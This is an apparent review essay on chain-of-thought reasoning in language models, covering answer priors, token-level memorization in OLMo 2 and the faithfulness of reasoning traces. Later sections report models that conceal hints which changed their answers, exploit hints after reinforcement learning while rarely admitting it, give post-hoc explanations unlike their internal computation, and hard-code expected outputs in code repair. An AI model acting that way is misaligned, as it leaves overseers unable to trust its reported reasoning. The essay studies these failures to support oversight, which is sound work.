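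These questions have no correct answer, so position can influence the choice more than it can on an exam question. When seven open models answered without reasoning steps, position never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally attractive. This pattern fits the Bayesian picture, in which a prior matters most when the evidence is weak. Buchanan and Foster don't give the same breakdown for answers with reasoning steps, so it is unclear whether reasoning also let position override a clear difference.

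### Larger models and reasoning models

Greater size does not seem to remove position bias. When Buchanan and Foster asked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose between two identical portfolios, the models nearly always favored one label. Neither option was better, and the models answered without reasoning steps, but the result shows that a strong model can still have a marked preference. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined where models put the correct option when they write multiple-choice questions. Larger models were often more biased than smaller ones. Reasoning versions were slightly less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts, but DeepSeek's reasoning model still had a strong bias.

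Training for reasoning has a clearer benefit when a model has to find information. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers depend on a set of documents. Reasoning models' accuracy varied less with document position than other models' accuracy did, which the paper attributes to the extra tokens they use to reason. But the two groups also differ in training, and a preference for documents in certain positions may have different causes from a preference for the letter C.

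The largest reduction comes from a test of confirmation bias. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models conclusions that later information could overturn, and compared how often they updated correctly when the new information agreed with their earlier view and when it did not. On problems that required reasoning from default assumptions, the ordinary version of Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 percentage points and an odds ratio of 93. The thinking version had a gap of 0.8 points and an odds ratio of 1.1. Both measures fell almost to the level of no bias, which a general rise in accuracy would not by itself produce. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap on these problems, at 93.5 points, so a newer and stronger model can still show the bias.

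This contrast with Llama 3.1 8B may come from what the models do in their chains of thought. A model trained to reason often revises and checks its work, while Llama had no such training and was limited to 100 tokens. None of these studies repeated the label base rate measurement on a reasoning model, so we don't know whether such a model would also favor C more after thinking.

Longer chains can accompany lower bias without causing it. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' values affect their answers to estimation questions. In most of the models, longer reasoning went with less bias, and in Claude Opus 4.7 this held for eight of nine questions. But the models also reasoned longer, and made more separate estimates, when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavored. The long chains therefore include more runs that began with a disfavored estimate,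 and the answers in those runs can look less biased even if the extra reasoning corrected nothing. This uneven checking is itself a form of confirmation bias, because a model that quickly accepts favored estimates and reworks disfavored ones will end up with too many favored ones.

A chain can also change a model's top choice without much changing its other preferences. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* compared the probabilities models gave to all the options with the distribution of people's answers. The content of the chain explained nearly all the variation in whether the top choice was correct, but little of the variation in how the models ranked the options or divided probability among them. The ranking and the probabilities still depended mainly on the model's priors, wherever the experimenters cut the chain. An accuracy score measures only the top choice, so it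 would miss this influence of the priors.

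## Memorized continuations inside the reasoning chain

Most of the studies so far judged a chain of thought by its final answer, but the prior can also affect single words inside the chain. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Huihan Li, You Chen and colleagues tried to trace such words to the training data. They used OLMo 2 13B Instruct because its training text is open and searchable. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) had released the model's weights, full training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints with *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. Li, Chen and colleagues found a correlation: wrong words in a chain often fit common phrases. Experiments that change the training data or the model itself show that such associations can affect behavior, but not that they caused these errors.

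### How the method scores a word

The method is called STIM, for Source-aware Token-level Identification of Memorization. At a given point in the chain, it takes the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability. It then counts how often each of them appears in the corpus together with certain other text, and computes Spearman's rank correlation between the 20 probabilities and the 20 counts. A score near 1 means that the model ranked its options much as the corpus does. There are three scores, which differ in the text used for the count:

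| Score | What the corpus count measures |
|---|---|
| Local | How often the candidate directly follows the words just before it |
| Mid-range | How often it appears with five influential words from the model's earlier output |
| Long-range | How often it appears with five influential words from the question |

To find the influential words, the researchers altered parts of the text and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They treated the source with the highest of the three scores as dominant.

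A smaller example with five candidates and invented numbers shows the calculation. The model has just written "appearing" and is about to give a number:

| Candidate | Model's probability | Rank | Count of "appearing" plus the number | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 1 | 900 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 25% | 2 | 300 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 15% | 3 | 700 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 4 | 500 | 3 | 1 |
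| 7 | 5% | 5 | 100 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 6)/(5 × 24) = 0.7. The study's "memorization" is therefore closer to a local prior than to the recall of a particular passage.

This example is based on a real case in which OLMo 2 was asked how often "pitanga" appears in a list that repeats two fruit names, pitanga and yumberry. The list as printed has nine items, six of them pitangas. OLMo 2 went through the list item by item, then wrote that pitanga was "appearing 5 times at positions 1, 2, 5, 7, and 10" and answered 5. At the token "5", the local score was 0.81, the mid-range score 0.24 and the long-range score 0.03. "Appearing 5" is a frequent phrase in the corpus, so Huihan Li and colleagues conclude that familiar wording influenced the model more than the actual count did.

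The example is less clear than it looks, because the model named five positions. If it had already misread several items in its numbered lines, 5 was the right total for a faulty list, and the error came earlier. Alternatively, it may have chosen 5 first and then made up positions to match. The printed output leaves out most of the numbered lines, so either is possible. (The model also mentions a tenth element, so the printed list has probably lost an item, but the count would still be at least six.)

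In a second example, OLMo 2 correctly wrote the result of a base-2 multiplication as 10010110 but converted it to 180 instead of 150. The researchers attribute the error to 180's association with numbers in the question. But 180 in base 2 is 10110100, which, like the correct result, has four ones and four zeros, so the model may just have assigned some digits the wrong place values.

### Accuracy on common and rare inputs

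The study used four tasks, each in a common and a rare version. The word problems came from GSM8K, a set of school math questions, and the formulas came from the solutions to those problems. Counting used lists of two fruits. In the common version of the capitalization task, the model had to put a book title into title case, and in the rare version it had to capitalize only the last word. These are OLMo 2's scores:

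| | Direct, common | Direct, rare | Steps, common | Steps, rare | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula calculation | 33.3% | 11.3% | 89.8% | 39.3% | 22.0 → 50.5 | 3.9 → 13.6 |
| Counting | 40.5% | 21.4% | 43.1% | 19.2% | 19.1 → 23.9 | 2.5 → 3.2 |
| Capitalization | 87.5% | 47.8% | 26.7% | 53.1% | 39.7 → −26.4 | 7.6 → 0.3 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, OLMo 2 scored 82.0% on the common version of the word problems and 25.6% on the rare version. The study doesn't report scores without chain-of-thought for this task because they were so low.

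Huihan Li and colleagues conclude that written steps widen the accuracy gap between common and rare inputs, except in capitalization. For formulas, the gap widens both in percentage points and in odds. But steps multiplied accuracy by 2.7 on common formulas and by 3.5 on rare ones, so accuracy on rare formulas rose from 34% to 44% of accuracy on common ones. By that measure, steps made the model slightly less dependent on familiar inputs. There is less reason than usual to prefer the odds ratio here, because rare formulas may simply involve harder calculations.

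On counting, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 2.6 points for common lists and lowered it by 2.2 points for rare ones. These changes are small, and faulty worked examples in the prompts make them hard to interpret. One example gives a count of one "keule" for a list that, as printed, contains only "pequi".

Capitalization reverses the pattern, almost entirely because writing out steps reduced accuracy on ordinary titles by 61 points. Huihan Li and colleagues suggest that the model can recall a well-known title directly, while going through it word by word gives it more chances to make a mistake. GPT-4 similarly got worse at familiar ukulele chords when it wrote out steps. The rare version of the capitalization task is also easier to carry out in steps because it requires only one change, while title case requires a decision about every word, including whether a word like "for" stays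 in lower case.

### Rare inputs that are also harder

In the other tasks, the rare version is often harder as well as less common. The researchers made rare formulas and word problems in three ways and then pooled the results:

- They enlarged the numbers, so that 220 + 23 − 80 became 2437 + 270 − 897.
- They divided the numbers by 100, which produced decimals.
- They converted the numbers to base 2, so that a man drives for 11 hours at 111100 miles per hour (3 hours at 60).

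All three changes make the correct answer rarer as a piece of text, but they also add digits, decimal places or an unfamiliar procedure. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested much stronger frontier models and found that addition became unreliable in all of them as the numbers got longer. Misaligned digits and wrong carries in borderline cases together made up 88% of the errors in Claude Opus 4.1, 63% in GPT-5 and 92% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carrying errors were largely consistent with a fixed chance of failure at each borderline carry. This is the same noisy step execution that appeared in ciphers, and it doesn't require a bias toward common numbers.

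The counting lists have the same problem. A list counted as rare if its fruits were uncommon or if it had more than 20 items, so a list of 50 apples and pears was in the rare group. The lists had five lengths from 10 to 50 and five levels of fruit frequency. If these were combined evenly, nearly four fifths of the rare lists had more than 20 items. The model typically made its first mistake around the eighth step in both groups, which suggests that list length mattered more than the names of the fruits. Ait Hou and colleagues avoided this problem by varying word rarity and list length separately.

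### Which words go wrong

To study the errors, Huihan Li and colleagues sampled 200 wrong and 200 correct answers for each version of each task. A separate model trained to grade reasoning steps picked out the first faulty step in each wrong chain, and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in it. For those tokens, these were the shares in which each source had the highest score:

| | Local | Mid-range | Long-range |
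|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, common | 67% | 13% | 20% |
| Word problems, rare | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Formulas, common | 52% | 19% | 30% |
| Formulas, rare | 44% | 25% | 30% |
| Counting, common | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| Counting, rare | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Capitalization, common | 65% | 14% | 21% |
| Capitalization, rare | 65% | 19% | 17% |

According to the study's abstract, local memorization leads to up to 67% of wrong tokens. That figure is the share of wrong tokens in one condition for which the local score was the highest of the three. One source always ranks first, even when all three scores are low, and a random choice would pick each source a third of the time. The breakdown also covers only wrong tokens, so it doesn't show whether the local score is highest more often for wrong tokens than for correct ones.

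The local score's definition gives it a further advantage. STIM looks for the longest preceding phrase that occurs in the corpus together with the token the model chose. The model always chose its most likely token, so the chosen token is also the top candidate. A long enough phrase may occur in the corpus only with that token, in which case the other 19 candidates tie at zero and the correlation is automatically 0.38. In a repeat of the analysis with OLMo 2 7B, the highest of the three scores averaged 0.46 on word problems and 0.38 on capitalization. We don't know how often such ties occurred, but scores of this size are not strong evidence by themselves.

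The scores do help to locate errors. These are the results for the 13B model, compared with picking tokens at random from the faulty step:

| | Top-scoring token was wrong | Random | A wrong token was in the top three | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 46% | 16% | 67% | 35% |
| Formulas | 41% | 21% | 68% | 41% |
| Counting | 21% | 10% | 46% | 38% |
| Capitalization | 17% | 10% | 46% | 40% |
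| All tasks | 31% | 14% | 57% | 38% |

The top-scoring token was wrong about twice as often as a random one, but in more than two thirds of the steps the mistake was elsewhere. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because the candidates include words such as "Rick" and "killed", while errors in a calculation are mostly in the numbers. A rule that always picked the number after the equals sign might do as well, but the study doesn't test one. Local scores were no better than long-range scores at finding errors. Averaged over the tasks, the token with the top local score was wrong in 30% of cases, and the token with the top long-range score was wrong in 31%.

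The labels may also contain mistakes. As a check on the grading model, the researchers report that GPT-4o failed to find a wrong token in only 0.5–2.5% of the selected steps. But the prompt told GPT-4o that the step was wrong and required it to choose at least one token, so it had little opportunity to disagree.

### Correct and incorrect steps

Scores were higher for rare inputs than for common ones in three of the four tasks. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on common inputs, but lower scores on rare inputs. Huihan Li and colleagues argue that this happens because familiar patterns usually fit familiar problems but mislead the model on unusual ones.

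The reversal is small in the 7B model. On common inputs, correct steps averaged 0.392 across word problems and capitalization, and incorrect steps averaged 0.356. On rare inputs, the averages were 0.443 for correct steps and 0.468 for incorrect ones.

A different measure of memorization shows the same reversal. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of the words of well-known riddles and measured how closely they reproduced the rest. For each standard deviation increase in memorization, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original riddles but 0.76 times as high on altered riddles, where the remembered answer no longer applied. This measure is easier to interpret than the STIM scores because it directly tests whether a model can reproduce the text.

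### Why a correlation with frequency is not a cause

A language model learns from the frequencies in its training text, so its probabilities should correlate with corpus counts at most points in a chain, whether the next word is right or wrong. The correlation can also arise because small numbers are both common in text and reasonable guesses when counting a short list. A model that had counted roughly could therefore rank its options much as the corpus does without relying on any phrase.

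Even if the prior supplied the wrong number, it may not have caused the failure. OLMo 2 might first lose track of the count and then write a common number. Frequency would explain why it wrote 5 instead of 7, but the counting error would have caused the failure. Making "appearing 5" rarer would then change the wrong answer without correcting it.

*Where RL Breaks* (2026) explicitly acknowledges a similar problem. It ranks phrases such as "let's recheck" by how often chains containing them end in a correct answer. A low figure shows that the phrase tends to appear when the model is already having difficulty, not that writing it makes a correct answer less likely.

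The counts are also somewhat uncertain. Huihan Li and colleagues describe OLMo 2's training corpus as Dolma 1.7, but according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), only five of the seven parts of the pretraining mix came from Dolma 1.7. The other two were web pages from a collection called DCLM and code from StarCoder. The model was then trained further on other data. These differences should matter little for a common phrase like "appearing 5", but they could matter more for rare strings of digits.

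### Changing the training data

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence by changing the training text and retraining early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 7B. For facts such as the capital of France, the researchers replaced documents that mention both "Paris" and "France" with unrelated ones in the data used just before the model learned the fact. They then repeated that part of the training. Accuracy on the affected facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. It fell to that level only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name. Moving documents with both names to an earlier point in training made the model learn some facts sooner, but not all. Co-occurrence therefore affects what a model learns but is only part of the cause.

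Frequency can also determine which of two rules a model prefers. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on mixtures of correct solutions and solutions that followed one consistent false rule. When 60% of the solutions were false, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were false, they preferred it in 90% of pairs.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the idea of a phrase that triggers a continuation. In a late stage of Olmo 3 7B's training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the artificial reasoning examples. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of this data and repeated the training stage. When they started the model's answers to math problems with "Chicken", its accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for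 a model trained on the unedited sample. The model trained on unedited data tended to continue with words like "Little", and on one problem it made up a question about chicken nuggets. The model trained on edited data continued with words such as "Let" or "so" and worked on the given problem.

The same method worked on an instruction. Replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data raised accuracy with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" from 6% to 17%. "Think step by step" gave 15%. At least some of the benefit of the usual CoT instruction can therefore come from the text that followed it in training rather than from its meaning.

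The preceding text also matters. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of an answer, accuracy was about 70%, compared with 38% without it. Inserting it at the start of a later paragraph lowered accuracy to 23–30%. A simple association between one word and the words after it would not predict this difference. These experiments also changed the style of the whole response, and they didn't test whether a common phrase makes a model write a particular wrong number.

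### Changing the chain or the model

Other experiments leave the training data alone and change the chain. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families answer questions with a finished chain already in the prompt, and then scrambled the chain. These are results for two of their model setups, one on difficult exam questions and one on competition math:

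| | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 49.9% | 7.3% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 28.3% |
| Groups of three words kept together | 78.3% | 43.7% |
| Groups of five words kept together | 81.3% | 58.0% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 79.7% |
| Full chain | 84.2% | 76.7% |

On the exam questions, short phrases recovered most of the benefit of the chain, but on the math problems in this setup, the model needed longer stretches of text. Wang and Wei also copied the network's internal states from the three-word version into a run with fully shuffled words. Copying them in the early and middle layers restored most of the difference in how strongly the model favored the correct answer.

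This supports the idea that local wording strongly affects what a model does next, but it isn't evidence that memorized phrases cause the effect. A three-word phrase can contain an intermediate result, which is useful no matter how rare the phrase is. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the chains must have supplied more than related vocabulary.

Words that plan the next step may matter more than numbers. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a reasoning model took over from a base model at selected points in an answer. Planning words made up only 1.9% of the base model's tokens but 33% of those the reasoning model replaced. The reasoning model intervened less often than expected in routine arithmetic.

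Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited the weights of OLMo 2 7B, a smaller version of the model in the STIM study. They removed components that contribute little across the training data as a whole but are active when the model recites memorized passages. The share of such passages the model could reproduce exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Its accuracy was 66–74% of the original on math tasks and 95–106% on logical reasoning tasks.

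In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same chain as the original up to the final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic facts, or that precise calculation may depend on specialized components that the edit also removed. If the first explanation is right, memorization was helping the model get the sum right, as it seems to do on the common inputs in the STIM study.

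None of these experiments changed how often a particular number follows a particular phrase in OLMo 2's training data. To test the explanation of the fruit-list error, researchers could make "appearing 6" more common than "appearing 5" there, retrain the model and give it the same lists. If its wrong answers shifted from 5 to 6, the phrase would be influencing which number it writes. If it also began to miscount lists of five it had previously counted correctly, the phrase would be causing errors too.

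## Whether a reasoning trace can be read as the computation

Someone who reads a chain of thought as an explanation may be making any of three separate assumptions: that the model needed the steps to reach its answer, that the steps determined the answer, or that they include everything that influenced it. For example, GPT-4 needed to write out the letters to decode ciphers, but it often gave the right word when those letters were wrong, and its chains did not mention the preference for common words that probably corrected the errors.

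Researchers often rely on these claims without testing them. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers about CoT from 2024 and 2025. They estimate that in 21.7% of them, the central argument holds only if the chain reflects the model's computation.

### A different test for each claim

| Claim | Experiment | Result that counts against it |
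|---|---|---|
| The model needs the steps | Remove the chain or cut it short | The answer stays the same |
| The steps determine the answer | Change a step and let the model continue | The answer stays the same, although the changed steps lead elsewhere |
| The steps include everything that influenced the answer | Change something in the prompt | The answer changes, but the chain doesn't mention the cause |

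*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines similar properties mathematically for a prompt P, a chain C and an answer A. A chain is "sufficient" if someone who sees only the chain can predict the answer, so the remaining uncertainty, H(A | C), is low. It is "complete" if the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer once the chain is known, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero. It is "necessary" if altering the chain changes the answer. A transcript alone can't establish necessity, because a model that took its answer directly from the prompt could have written the same chain. Sufficiency doesn't show that the model used the chain to reach its answer either, since a chain that ends with "so the answer is B" is sufficient even if the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the chain.

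Jia and colleagues compared two models on hard science questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. Yet Qwen3's answers shifted less when the researchers blocked its access to its chain of thought. They conclude that blocking access is an unreliable way to measure how much a model needs its chain. Qwen3 may instead have described its influences well but needed its chain less.

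### Cutting and altering the chain

In 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks, with 100 chains per question. In one experiment, the researchers cut each chain after every sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they used a second model to put a mistake into one sentence, then let the first model continue from there. These are the average shares of answers that changed on five of the tasks:

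| | Chain cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The chain mattered a great deal for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. On LogiQA, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so a model's answers can depend on its chain even when accuracy barely improves. Rewording the chains left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that they helped through their content, not through information hidden in the phrasing.

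How much a model depended on the chain also varied with its ability. On seven of the eight tasks, writing steps changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, writing steps changed the answer less often when the model was larger or the problem was easier.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern in newer but still small models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its chain, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. These are the shares of continuations that ended in a wrong answer:

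| | GSM8K (school math) | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed planted errors more often on tasks where they were less accurate. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 usually recovered, even on tasks where its accuracy was low. Some of the figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. People who checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations found that 24% had followed the error, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels.

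Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the explained variation to difficulty and very little to the kind of error. But on one hard arithmetic task, changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while planting a misleading statement did so only 18.6% of the time. An error within the calculation can evidently do much more harm than one outside it. The experiment measures only how strongly the written chain constrains what the model writes next, so it can't show whether the chain reflects the model's internal computation.

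Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, planted longer passages in 12 open reasoning models, using 7,186 problems from seven kinds of task. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put it at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model go on. They counted a case as faithful if it met three conditions:

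1. Without the planted argument, the model's reasoning and answer agree.
2. With it, they also agree, or the model identifies the flaw before it changes course.
3. The planted argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

By this standard, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful. The share of faithful cases ranged from 26% for Magistral Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and from 24% on programming to 70% on legal questions. Most unfaithful cases failed the second condition. For example, in what Han and colleagues call a silent correction, a model accepts the flawed argument in its reasoning and then gives the right answer without explanation. They suggest this is common in math and programming because the model has to fix an error there before it can finish.

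Reasoning and answer seldom disagreed without a planted argument, so the 49.7% does not estimate how often ordinary traces are misleading. The third condition is also questionable, because the published formula counts a model as unfaithful if it points out the flaw and returns to its original answer, even though the reader could see exactly what happened from the trace.

Han and colleagues also found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the faithful share from 60% to 46% in MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% in Olmo 3 7B. They suggest that current rewards depend on the format and the final answer, so making the steps agree with that answer doesn't increase the reward.

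Even an unaltered trace can contain less useful work than its length suggests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 often returned to approaches it had already examined. When asked to draw objects with text characters or simulate physical events, the model identified the important parts but did not combine them properly or build on its drafts. A long trace with several checks may therefore contain little independent confirmation.

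### Whether the chain mentions what changed the answer

Researchers test whether a reasoning trace is complete by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues added six kinds of hint to exam questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than chains that mentioned it, so a chain's length does not show that it is complete.

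Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions, which produced 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer. The share of chains that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share also depended on the type of hint. It was 36% for a claim about the model's own earlier answer, 54% for a professor's opinion and 79% for a leaked answer key.

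DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints at a rate of 75% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the first study. The rates may differ because Young's hints were more explicit, because the model had changed, or because the two studies judged acknowledgment differently. Two of Young's classifiers also gave different overall rates, 70% and 83%, on the same 10,276 cases. A single percentage is therefore a poor summary of how complete a model's written reasoning is.

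A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses, so a reader who sees only the final response is less likely to see the hint mentioned. Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. According to Young, the 2025 study also found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

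A chain that omits a hint may still have contributed to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any readable account must leave out much of what a network computes, so an account with omissions may be incomplete without being false. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of chains failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. But when they replaced those chains with three dots, the answer changed in up to 60% of cases, depending on the model and the hint. They also found that a hint could act partly through a chain that never mentioned it, perhaps by steering the model toward facts that favor one option.

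Their other argument is weaker. When Gemma 3 4B answered each question 16 times, the chance that at least one chain mentioned a professor's suggestion was close to 90%, which they take as a sign that many omissions are due to compression. But a model that mentions the suggestion in only 13% of its chains would reach about 90% over 16 independent attempts, and someone who reads one chain would usually not see it mentioned.

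### When the model can't do the task without steps

If a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, those steps should be better evidence of how it solved it. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many dependent operations it can carry out before it produces a token, but once it has written an intermediate result, it can start the next operation from there. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured how much three open models from 2024 need these steps on different tasks.

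The models answered either directly, in most tasks with a limit of 32 tokens, or with written steps. Steps raised average accuracy by 60.6 percentage points on GSM8K but by only 3.2 points on MMLU. On GSM8K, the benefit was largest for problems with many calculations. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 32B:

| Calculations in the problem | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.2% | 53.8% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
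| With steps | 97.9% | 94.8% | 91.5% | 92.9% |

The last column covers only 14 problems, but the column before it already shows a clear decline in direct accuracy. When Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems, reasoning steps still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 points in each model, so memorized answers can't explain the gain.

This is good evidence that the models need written steps for long calculations. A correct trace for a problem with five dependent calculations probably includes work that the model could not have done without writing it out. The inference is weaker for an individual trace. Qwen 32B solved 40% of the GSM8K problems directly and 94% with steps, so up to about 43% of its correct chains could be for problems it could have solved without written steps.

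A model may also need to write something before answering without needing those particular steps. Written steps give it both more computation and a record of its results, and Kurtulush notes that the experiment can't separate the two effects. This distinction matters more for newer models, since DeepSeek V3 improved on some sums when it received only meaningless filler.

Even when a model needs its steps, they may not determine the answer. Steps helped most on GSM8K in Kurtulush's study, but planted errors also affected Gemma least on that benchmark. These findings come from different models, but they are compatible, because a model may need its intermediate results as a whole and still be able to redo any one of them from the question and the surrounding lines. An error in such a trace therefore doesn't mean that the answer is wrong.

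The small gain on MMLU is equally hard to interpret. Direct accuracy was already 69–82%, possibly helped by test questions in the training data, so there was less room for improvement. The steps could also have changed many answers while leaving average accuracy almost the same, as they did on LogiQA.

### Why an answer prior is hard to see

An experimenter can add a hint to a prompt, remove it and compare the results, but an answer prior is part of the model's weights. It affects the probability of every token the model writes and need not appear as a step in the reasoning trace. A model can favor STAY without writing that STAY is a common word, just as it can favor "the" after "in" without giving a reason.

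What a reader can notice depends on where the prior acts. Suppose the correct decoding is STAZ:

| Where the prior acts | What the model writes | What the reader can notice |
|---|---|---|
| In a step | S, T, A, Y, then STAY | Nothing, unless the reader decodes the last letter |
| In the choice between two attempts | Only the attempt that ended in STAY | Nothing about the attempt it dropped |
| In the final answer | S, T, A, Z, then STAY | The answer doesn't match the letters |

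The last case leaves a contradiction in the trace. There is also a contradiction when the prior corrects a mistake, but few readers will look for it because the answer is right. On questions without such mechanical steps, a model that favors an option from the start can write a coherent argument for it, as in the studies of confirmation bias.

One of Young's hints resembled a prior. It added no text and only reordered the options so that a particular wrong answer was always in position A. There were no keywords to search for, and Young left this hint out of the comparison between hint types.

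A model can also give a standard explanation for a calculation it did differently. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its internal activity included a shortcut that combined "something near 36" with "something near 60", alongside more exact addition. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits in the usual way. The model gave this explanation after answering, not as a chain of thought that led to the answer. Barez and colleagues argue that researchers can detect shortcuts of this kind only with access to the network's internals, because the text is coherent.

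### Checks a reader can run

The simplest check is to cover the final answer and recompute it from the written steps, by joining the letters for a cipher or combining the intermediate results for a sum. A mismatch shows that something besides the written steps affected the answer. Even when the answers match, the model may have chosen its answer first and written steps that lead to it. Recomputing the answer also won't reveal a prior that changed a step, so it helps to check each step against the question too. A short program is a better checker than another language model, which might share the same prior and read S, T, A, Z as STAY.

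Testing whether answer probability affects accuracy requires many questions, half with probable answers and half with improbable ones, matched on procedure, length and number of tokens. About 200 questions in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. Scoring the steps separately from the answers shows where the difference arises. The test cannot show whether answer probability affected any single trace. If a model gets nearly every question right, the questions may be too easy to reveal an effect. A difference in accuracy could also come from something else that varies between the groups, such as how hard the words are to spell.

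Changing the rule tests whether the model is following the procedure or relying on the procedure being familiar. The test works best when the correct answer stays the same, for example when the model decodes "mariner" from rot-12 instead of rot-13. Repeating it with an improbable word helps separate the effect of a rare rule from that of a rare answer. If the answer must change, the reader can look for the one the familiar rule would give, such as the base-10 answer 83 for 46 + 37 in base 9. But a reader can't tell from lower accuracy alone whether the new rule is less familiar or simply harder. A model that succeeds under both rules may still have reached its answers without using the steps it wrote.

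The last option is to have the model write a program and let a computer run it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* describes earlier work by Lyu and colleagues that did this, so the visible procedure produced the answer. The reader should take the result from the computer, because the model could miscopy it. The program may also misstate the problem or already contain the answer. Jia and colleagues describe the second problem in code repair, where a model can write a table of the expected outputs while its reasoning describes a genuine search for the bug. Running the program on new inputs would expose such a table. But a program that passes this test doesn't show how the model reaches an answer without one, because the computer carried out the steps.
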